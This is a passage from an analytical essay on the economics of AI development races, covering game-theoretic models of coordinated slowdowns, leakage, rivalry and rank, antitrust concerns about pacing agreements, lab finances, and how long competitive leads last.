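Restraint in AI could leak in similar ways. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems could leave a company that has paused, and investors could follow them. Chips that the company no longer buys would be available to its rivals, perhaps at a lower price. The leakage would be hard to measure, because developers keep much of the information about their staffing and purchasing private.

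Leakage changes who joins an agreement. Take three developers with b = 1 and c = 1.5, so that without leakage two of them sign and the third races. Suppose the outsider makes up 40 percent of the development that the signatories forgo. Each signatory then receives a benefit of 1.2 and gives up 1.5, so the agreement is not worth having. If all three sign, there is no outsider and so no leakage. Each member has a net gain of 1.5, and none will leave, because the other two would then stop holding back. In this illustration, leakage makes a partial agreement unworkable but helps keep a complete one stable. This is more encouraging for three developers than for 190 countries, because a complete agreement is easier to reach among three.

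Rivals may also respond to restraint by slowing down themselves. In Gan's model, three labs each put half of their compute into research on new capabilities. If one of them cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent. The response to a smaller cut depends on the number of labs. With two, the rival always slows a little. With three, the rivals slow only if the commercial prize for the winner is worth more than three times the stake that each lab keeps whoever wins. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that stake. Otherwise they speed up or stay as they are. The labs in this model cannot hire each other's staff or buy each other's chips, so leakage might cancel some of the slowdown.

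### What happens when more firms share the same resources

Competition also affects how each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that arriving first is enormously valuable and that AGI may be catastrophic. In the model, each firm has limited resources. Spending on speed raises its chance of being first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely and delays AGI. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

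One paper finds that when more firms split a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

A simpler contest helps to explain why. Suppose that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals will win however slowly it goes. A firm with one equal rival that goes 1 percent faster improves its chance by about 0.5 percent. With two rivals the improvement is about 0.67 percent, and with nine it is 0.9. Merging ten firms into five would thus reduce the temptation only slightly, while merging two into one would remove it. (This is an illustration and not the model that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use.)

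Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. With more firms than that, each expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Whether a limit on compute would help also depends on this critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than the critical number, but safer when there are fewer, because firms under less pressure spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A compute cap could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, as can a cautious public project. If one firm can convincingly commit to going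 slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

These results depend on two strong simplifications. Each firm chooses only once, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes, so it cannot watch its rivals and respond. Total resources are also fixed, whereas a new company usually brings its own money and chips.

Gan drops the second assumption and lets every lab keep its own compute as others enter. Racing still gets worse:

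| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

The direction of these results is more reliable than the numbers. Gan took the 75 percent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. If each new lab adds its own risk instead of taking a share of a fixed total, labs do not necessarily race harder once there are more than three. Even then, the total risk rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

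More competition can also make companies more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may rush to deploy AI when being first is an advantage, but may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. The paper studies the timing of deployment, though, and a firm can postpone a product while developing its next model as fast as ever.

### Is a coordinated slowdown a cartel?

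Having few developers makes an agreement to slow down easier to reach, but also makes it look like a cartel. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to coordinate a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition reduces the value of a subscription (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

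According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that safety requires slowing down but object to private companies settling the terms among themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Critics cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* warn that even government intervention could mainly protect the companies already at the top.

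The main American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts condemn some agreements outright, including price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output, and judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A deal to slow down together could count as a restriction of output, and Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would then save it. A deal to invest jointly in safety research, with each company still setting its own timetable, would be much more likely to be upheld.

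The Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument for limiting competition before. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that this argument should be made to Congress.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The case is only a partial precedent for companies that want to be safer, because the carmakers conspired to be less safe than the technology allowed. It does show that regulators treat the pace of technical development as something companies must compete on.

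Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The American antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024. In 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, but they had not issued one when *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies could start without one. Altman's claim is plausible for the first step of Amodei's plan, in which outside evaluators work inside each company, because no company needs its rivals' consent to admit them. It is much less plausible for shared limits on training compute.

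Gan defends a common limit on research by arguing that it would free compute for serving customers, and so differs from an agreement on prices or output. But Gan concedes that this does not prove customers would be better off, since they would also wait longer for better models.

Bueno de Mesquita argues in UChicago Harris that companies may support industry-wide rules because such rules relieve the pressure to neglect safety. That support may still be self-interested, since a cartel and a safety agreement can benefit the same companies. The difference is whether everyone else benefits too. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) even includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

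### Companies and governments

A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals, so governments can impose limits that companies may not lawfully agree on. The plaintiffs in California say they do not object to companies asking for regulation.

Governments can also make a wider agreement possible. Suppose there are four companies, two in each of two countries, with b = 1 and c = 2.5. If the companies negotiate for themselves, three sign and gain 0.5 each, while the fourth races and gains 3. Now suppose each government decides for its two companies and counts their combined gains. If only one government held its companies back, they would lose 5 in total and gain only 4, so neither government would do it alone. If both governments hold back, every company gains 1.5. If either government withdrew, the other would follow and the gain would vanish, so all four companies stay in the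 agreement.

This assumes that each government can bind its companies and wants to. In 1988 Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader needs terms that both the other government and the political forces at home will accept. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists coordination among domestic companies and reducing racing between nations as separate research questions. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the other. In the United States, the heads of the leading companies asked for help in slowing down, but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

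Coordination among companies can even make agreement among governments harder. The second step of Amodei's plan is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and only the third includes governments like China's. Tom's Hardware reports that in his essay he also wished to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state-run newspaper China Daily compared the proposal to a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

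## How much of the temptation to race comes from wanting to outrank rivals?

The linear model includes only the benefit b and the cost c of holding back, not any wish to be ahead of rivals. That simplification is reasonable for coal but may be a bad one for AI, where Amodei, for example, hopes for a wider American lead.

### What holding back costs

Abatement costs money, partly because countries have to replace power plants, vehicles and boilers sooner than they otherwise would. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would reduce world output in 2050 by 2.6 to 4.2 percent, compared with no new climate policies, and that limiting it to 2 degrees would reduce output by 1.3 to 2.7 percent. These figures come from economic models, so no auditor can check them, and they leave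 out the climate damage that abatement prevents.

Abatement has domestic benefits that offset some of its cost. A country that burns less coal has cleaner air and fewer deaths from heart and lung disease, and the panel found that these health benefits could equal or exceed the cost of abatement. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that the 20 largest emitters would on average benefit from a carbon price of about $58 a tonne, even without counting the climate benefits. In the linear model, c is the cost minus these domestic benefits.

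Restraint in AI saves the large cost of development, though it does not clean the air as cutting emissions does. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified them. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports spending of $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) reports that $19.2 billion of that spending went to research and development. Without the research and development, the operating loss would have been $1.7 billion instead of $20.9 billion.

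Anthropic published its accounts when it went public in autumn 2026. The figures for 2025 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, and those for the third quarter of 2026 from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). American rules require the annual accounts in such a filing to be audited, but not the interim ones. The only sources for OpenAI's third quarter are press reports of an investor presentation, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises.

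| | Revenue | Operating loss | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | Audited, leaked |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | Annual accounts, audit required |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Press reports, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | Interim accounts, no audit required |

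By the end of October Anthropic was selling at a rate of $81 billion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Adding four times OpenAI's quarterly revenue brings the total to about $120 billion, or roughly 0.1 percent of world output. Limiting warming costs more than ten times that share. But investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading, so they expect far more from AI than today's sales.

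A company that paused might not save as much as these accounts suggest, because it has already promised to buy the computing power. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Some of that amount depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver, and a company that trained less could use the chips to serve customers.

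The larger difference from abatement is that the cost of restraint depends heavily on what rivals do. If OpenAI alone had stopped its research in 2025, its customers could have moved to better models elsewhere, but there would have been no better models to move to if every developer had stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as promising to admit outside evaluators whatever others do, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. The company has still accepted some delay alone, putting off training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

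### Adding rank to the linear model

The linear model can include rank with one more term. In this illustration, each player has a level of 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back, and its payoff increases by p times the difference between its own level and the average level of the others. This positional payoff is zero for every player if all of them race or all hold back, and it always sums to zero across players.

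If k of the N players hold back, each of them now gains

kb − c − p(N − k)/(N − 1)

compared with a world in which everyone races. The last term is new. It is the rank that a member loses to those outside the agreement.

Take N = 10, b = 1 and c = 3.5 again, with p = 4.5. Four members would each gain 4 from their joint restraint and give up 3.5 by not racing, as before, but each would also lose 3 from being outranked by the six players still racing, so the agreement would no longer benefit them. Five members would each end up 1 worse off, and six would each be 0.5 better off, so k* is 6.

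| Value of rank (p) | Signatories (k*) | Gain per signatory | Gain per outsider | Extra gain from cheating | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 4.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 | 60% |
| 45 | 9 | 0.5 | 54 | 47.5 | 90% |
| 90 | 10 | 6.5 | – | 92.5 | 100% |

Rivalry therefore rules out small agreements but not a complete one. If all ten hold back, none loses rank, and each gains 6.5 however much it cares about being ahead. In the model without rank, a complete agreement was stable only when it was barely worth having, but in the model with rank and p = 90, it is stable and worth as much as possible.

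Strong rivalry makes the threat to resume racing believable. When rank is worth nothing and one of ten players leaves the agreement, the other nine keep holding back. If p is 90, each of the nine would lose 4.5 by holding back, so they resume racing and the one that left ends up with nothing. This happens whenever p is above 49.5. With a somewhat lower p, such as 45, nine players sign and one races and gains 54. Every player would want to be the one that races, and a real negotiation might well fail over who it should be.

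Rivalry also makes cheating much more attractive. A member that secretly races also moves up in rank by p, so its gain rises from c − b to c + p − b. In the complete agreement with p = 90, a cheat gets 99 in the first year, compared with 6.5 for complying. Suppose the others take a year to notice and then stop holding back for good. Complying is better only if a gain next year is worth at least 93 percent of the same gain now, compared with 28 percent when rank is worth nothing. If they notice within a month, the threshold falls from 93 to 44 percent. Rivalry therefore shifts the difficulty from getting members to join to getting them to comply, and the speed of detection matters more than it does for emissions.

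Two players will both still take part whatever the value of p, because there is no outsider to lose rank to, but each has more to gain by cheating.

This assumes that the players start level. If one is ahead, a freeze preserves its lead, and a rival that expected to catch up loses the rank it would have gained. A common ceiling that lets followers catch up instead erases the leader's advantage. Either agreement therefore changes the ranks the players can expect, and they will disagree about which to adopt.

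### Other ways of writing down rivalry

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the contest between two economies using a rivalry coefficient, ψ. Each side's security equals its own capability minus ψ times the other's. They conclude that the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side that pauses while the other continues loses relative security, and competition pushes both toward the least safety effort they can get away with.

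Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on ψ, the security each side loses for every unit of capability its rival adds. Suppose each side can add 10 units of capability. If both do, each side's security changes by 10 − 10ψ. If ψ is 0.5, both end up 5 better off, so the race does them no harm. If ψ is 1.5, both end up 5 worse off, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Catalini and colleagues need only a positive ψ for their argument because they also assume that faster progress reduces safety. Without that assumption, ψ has to be above 1 for the race to be a prisoner's dilemma.

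In the formula of Catalini and colleagues, a side gains 10 by advancing whether ψ is large or small. The coefficient ψ measures the harm that the advance does to the other side, as b does in the linear model of abatement. By contrast, p ties the racer's gain to the others' loss. The formula therefore fits two polluting neighbours about as well as two rival powers, even though they wrote it for an arms race.

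In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state races whenever the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's, even if both are negative. If leading is worth −10 and following −20, for example, both states race. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. This is right about an agreement that a party can break unnoticed, but too pessimistic about a complete agreement with quick detection. Under that agreement, a state no longer chooses between leading and following, because the others will resume as soon as it does.

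Rivalry makes a complete agreement easier to hold together in one respect and harder in another, so it is hard to place AI and climate change on one scale of difficulty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, does so with a "Tragedy Index" and finds transformative AI orders of magnitude harder to govern than climate change, but a single index cannot capture both effects.

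### How large is the contest?

The linear model shows what rank does but not how much it matters. Gan tries to estimate that in the model of three competing labs. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed.

Each lab in the model weighs the danger against the gains from arriving sooner. Gan measures the result as a hurdle, which is the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept the delay. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If one rule bound all the labs, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month. For racing labs it is about 8.3 percent, and it has three parts:

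| Part of the hurdle | Percent a month | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Money that arrives sooner is worth more, even to a lab without rivals |
| Hazard externality | 0.50 | Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds |
| Contest | 7.5 | A head start takes chances of winning away from the others |

The hazard externality resembles emissions because a polluter also bears only a fraction of the harm it causes. The contest, which resembles an arms race, works much like the positional term in the linear model because only differences in arrival dates matter. If every lab arrived a month earlier, each would have the same chance of winning as before.

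The temptation to outrank rivals depends on how much of the labs' combined stake goes to the winner and how much a head start helps. Gan assumes that half of the stake goes to the winner. A year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time rather than a third of the time.

Gan fitted that second quantity to the assumption that the labs spend half their compute on capability research, rather than measuring it. Discounting and the externality explain 0.75 of the 8.3 points, and Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the contest. If the danger is as large as the model assumes and labs still race this hard, something beyond discounting and the externality must be driving them. But that could be overconfidence about safety, so the 7.5 figure doesn't show that real labs care mainly about rank.

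The contest also looks less dominant when Gan measures the probability of catastrophe instead of the hurdle. That probability is 75 percent when labs race and 6 percent under a common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it causes, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

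When Gan repeated the exercise but lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the contest's average share of the temptation to race fell to 44 percent. The table gives the share of compute that labs would spend on capability research under each condition.

| | Catastrophe at full speed: 75% | Catastrophe at full speed: 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | 50% | 50% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it causes | 3.1% | 3.1% |
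| No contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |

In the model, if the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality are enough to push labs past 50 percent even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of a very bad outcome at 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about an 18-month dash to superhuman AI, for which the chance would presumably be higher. But a company whose leaders believe such numbers would race for reasons similar to a country's reasons for continuing to burn coal, and reassuring the company about its rivals would change little.

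The common rule in the model is also drastic, stretching the 18 months to 69 and cutting capability research almost to nothing. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule leaves 7.7 percent of compute for research and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. The rule maximises only the labs' own payoffs, which leaves out customers who would miss out on better models and people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would kill. Each lab in the model also picks one research share and keeps it, whatever its rivals turn out to be doing.

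Some of the policy results follow from the decomposition and probably depend less on the exact numbers. Requiring more safety work leaves the contest between labs in place. If all three labs have to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5, they race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. If they also follow a common rule on speed, the chance falls to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects little change of pace from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on how fast they develop.

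The opposite approach is to remove the contest without limiting speed. If every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and any lab that sped up or slowed down would change the whole industry's pace along with its own. In the model, the labs then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, and rivals abroad can read them too, which Gan leaves out of the model.

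### Which gains depend on rank?

AI companies earn much of their revenue without taking it from rivals. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, and OpenAI's by around 50 percent. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue stayed at about 63 percent, so nearly all of both companies' growth came from customers spending more. The Indian Express reports that customers who had spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were now spending about $900. They would be unlikely to increase their spending that much if better AI only helped them keep up with one another.

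Rank still affects how fast a company grows. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but Mowshowitz thinks its third quarter was weak partly because its models compared badly with its rivals'.

Some AI developers own part of a competitor, which somewhat weakens the rivalry, whereas governments have no such stake in a rival's army. According to Mint, Google owns about 13 percent of Anthropic and Amazon nearly 15 percent. If Anthropic takes business worth $100 from Google, about $13 of it comes back to Google through its shares.

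In the linear model, making AI less of a contest for rank reduces the temptation to cheat, but not what each party gives up under a complete agreement. Two cases with N = 10 and b = 1 have the same gain from cheating, 9. In the first, c is 3.5 and p is 6.5, so the benefit of racing comes mostly from rank, and each party gains 6.5 if all ten hold back. In the second, c is 9 and p is 1, so the benefit comes mostly from things that are useful in themselves, such as medicines and cheaper software, and each party gains only 1 if all ten hold back. When everyone holds back, no one loses rank, but everyone gives up the medicines and software. If c were above 10, all ten would be better off racing, which is deadlock.

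Military advantage depends more purely on rank, as with warships. A state that falls behind may lose a war before it can catch up, whereas a company can win back its customers with its next model. But even in military competition, the value of being ahead has limits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, p is smaller than advocates of racing suppose.

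Commercial and military advantage are hard to separate in an agreement, because the same model can write a company's software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. Governments that wanted to give up only the military contest would also have to restrict systems their own citizens pay for, and the commercial cost of doing so would rise as AI became more useful.

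## How large is the advantage of arriving first?

Gan's estimate of the contest between labs depends on assumptions about how much the winner gains and how much a head start helps, and nobody has measured either. If arriving first brings only a small or brief advantage, companies and governments have much less to fear from slowing down.

### What the winner would gain

The largest hoped-for advantage is faster research. A company whose AI systems can do its engineers' work can use them to build better systems, which can then help build even better ones, so rivals without such systems would fall further behind each month. A leader might also gain a lasting market position, because customers find it costly to switch and it can use their payments to buy the next generation of chips.

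Governments worry most about military superiority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the enemy's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

In climate policy, the nearest equivalent to these prizes is an industrial lead in clean technology. In 2022 the International Energy Agency put China's share of every stage of solar-panel manufacturing above 80 percent. Unlike the prize in AI, which goes to those that refuse to hold back, this lead goes to countries that move quickly toward the goals of a climate treaty.

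The gain from arriving first also differs from the gains in older arms races. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, point out that building more of an existing weapon brings diminishing returns. If two navies have 100 ships each, one more ship changes little. A programme to build the first nuclear weapon produces almost nothing until its final breakthrough, which changes the country's power at once. Stafford and Trager think AI is closer to the second case, although it also benefits its developers along the way. A country loses little by ending a naval build-up early, but if it stops just short of a breakthrough, it gives up most of what it was working for.

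### How a race makes developers careless

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

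In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that sees a rival succeed gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", so the advantage of arriving first is e. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cut its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 percent. Winning is worth about 0.5 more than losing, so this would raise its expected payoff by about 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster would now be one percentage point more likely, which would lower its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team changes its safety level.

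With five teams, the same cut still adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so the added danger lowers its expected payoff by only 0.002. The teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

Teams choose differently when they know a rival's strength. Suppose e is 1 and the leading team is 0.3 ahead in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a one-in-five chance of success to certain defeat. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without risking defeat, and this limit falls as its lead shrinks.

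If teams know only their own capabilities, strong teams expect to be ahead and take care, while weak teams take risks. A weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | µ | e | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
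| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

A smaller advantage from arriving first always reduces the risk. So does a larger µ, because cutting corners then adds little to a team's score compared with skill. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But knowing rivals' capability as well as one's own is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. When µ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capability face a 67 percent risk, compared with 78 percent if each knows only its own. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but when µ is 8 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces it slightly.

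The model cannot represent restraint as governments would practise it. Each team chooses only once, like the firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. No team can decline to build the AI, and the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relax the last of these assumptions. In their model of two competing states, the weaker one can win by luck. How often this happens depends on m, a number they call decisiveness. If two states are equally capable, and one drops all its safety work while the other drops none, the first wins 73 percent of the time when m is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when m is 6.

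More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's strength. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, open knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy if m, which measures decisiveness, is above 6, and safer if it is below. Governments that disclosed their progress to calm a rival would therefore risk making the race more dangerous if small leads decide it.

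The danger also increases if the loser's system, and not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Part of the benefit of a state's caution then goes to its rival, so each state has less reason to be careful. The racing states free-ride on each other's caution, as countries do in climate policy. If losing is as bad as a disaster and both sides' safety counts equally, states that don't know their own capabilities may keep only half as much safety as they would if only the winner's system were dangerous.

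Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States increased the project's funding, which reached 0.4 percent of national output in 1944. It later ran the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The history fits the model but doesn't test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations and concede that m is difficult to quantify.

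### When states can wait

States can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can deploy some version of the technology or wait. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits until it has mastered the technology can deploy it safely, but its rival may get there first. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e, which is always less than 1 in this model.

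Whether a state waits depends on e, which is how much worse losing the race is than winning it. Suppose two states are level and an early version of the technology would win the race 18 percent of the time, cause a disaster 2 percent of the time and otherwise do nothing. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so the expected value of waiting is −0.5e.

- If e is 0.5, waiting is worth −0.25 and deploying early is worth −0.22, so a state deploys.
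- If e is 0.1, waiting is worth −0.05 and deploying early is worth −0.06, so it waits.

The two choices are equally good when e is 0.2. Below that level, neither state gains by rushing, even though each would still like to win.

The danger also depends on how far apart the states are. A laggard with little chance of winning waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. But if enmity (e) is high and the laggard's early version is fairly effective, the laggard gambles because it has no better way to win. It becomes more careful if it draws level, since it can then get the same performance more safely. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A country that keeps a determined rival slightly behind, for example by restricting its supply of chips, might therefore keep it in the most dangerous position. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that anyone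 should help laggards catch up, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version a state can build causes a disaster 25 percent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which both states hold off, and deploy a tamer version only if the laggard catches up. If safety research lowers that risk to 15 percent, both deploy the most powerful version at once. With the parameters of Stafford and colleagues, moving from that equilibrium to immediate deployment raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 percent to about 16 percent. Once states are deploying their most powerful versions, though, any further improvement in safety reduces the danger.

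### A disaster that both sides would suffer

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that even a very large disaster would not stop the race, because a state suffers the disaster whether it leads or follows.

In the model, two states can deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. The system works with probability π, and the leader then takes the whole prize. Otherwise both states lose D. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80 percent and D is 1,000. The leader expects to gain 80 from success, lose 200 from disaster and spend 10 on deployment, for a total of −130. The follower expects −200, so leading is better by 70. If D doubles to 2,000, the leader expects −330 and the follower −400. Leading is still better by 70 because both states expect the same loss from disaster, so D cancels out of the comparison.

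The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. With these numbers, leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment is worth having for its own sake only if V exceeds 262.5. Between the two figures, each state races toward an outcome that it expects to be bad. If D is 2,000, the region extends to 512.5, so a worse disaster makes it larger. (The paper also gives a minimum size of D for the region to exist, but this doesn't follow from its own equations. In a winner-takes-all race, any risk of a shared disaster is enough.)

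Even a modest advantage over the follower can have this effect, because the disaster no longer affects the comparison and the advantage only has to cover the cost of deployment. In the illustration, if the follower receives a share of the benefits when the system works, the states keep racing until that share reaches about 44 percent.

The cancellation holds only if both states expect the same danger whichever of them deploys. If a state thinks its own system would work 80 percent of the time and its rival's only 70 percent, it also expects leading to reduce the chance of disaster, which is worth another 100. It would then deploy even if the system were worth nothing. If it trusted its rival's safety work more than its own, the difference in risk would be a reason to let the rival go first.

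The paper assumes by default that the rival will accelerate once a race has begun, so it leaves out the case in which neither state deploys, which would be worth 0 to both. Its result therefore applies to states that no longer expect the other side to show restraint.

### How long do leads last?

Leads in AI have so far been short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it for about a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model anyone could download, with similar scores on mathematics and programming tests. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

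Market leads have not lasted either. OpenAI had much higher revenue than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic had overtaken it by the third quarter of 2026. If a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5, as Gan assumes, a seven-month lead would give a lab only a 63 percent chance of winning a two-lab race.

This record may be a poor guide to a race for AGI, because followers have caught up partly by studying what leaders released. They can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train their own models on its models' answers. A company that kept its strongest system for its own research would give followers less to learn from. Lags measured from public releases also leave out systems that a company uses only internally.

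### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

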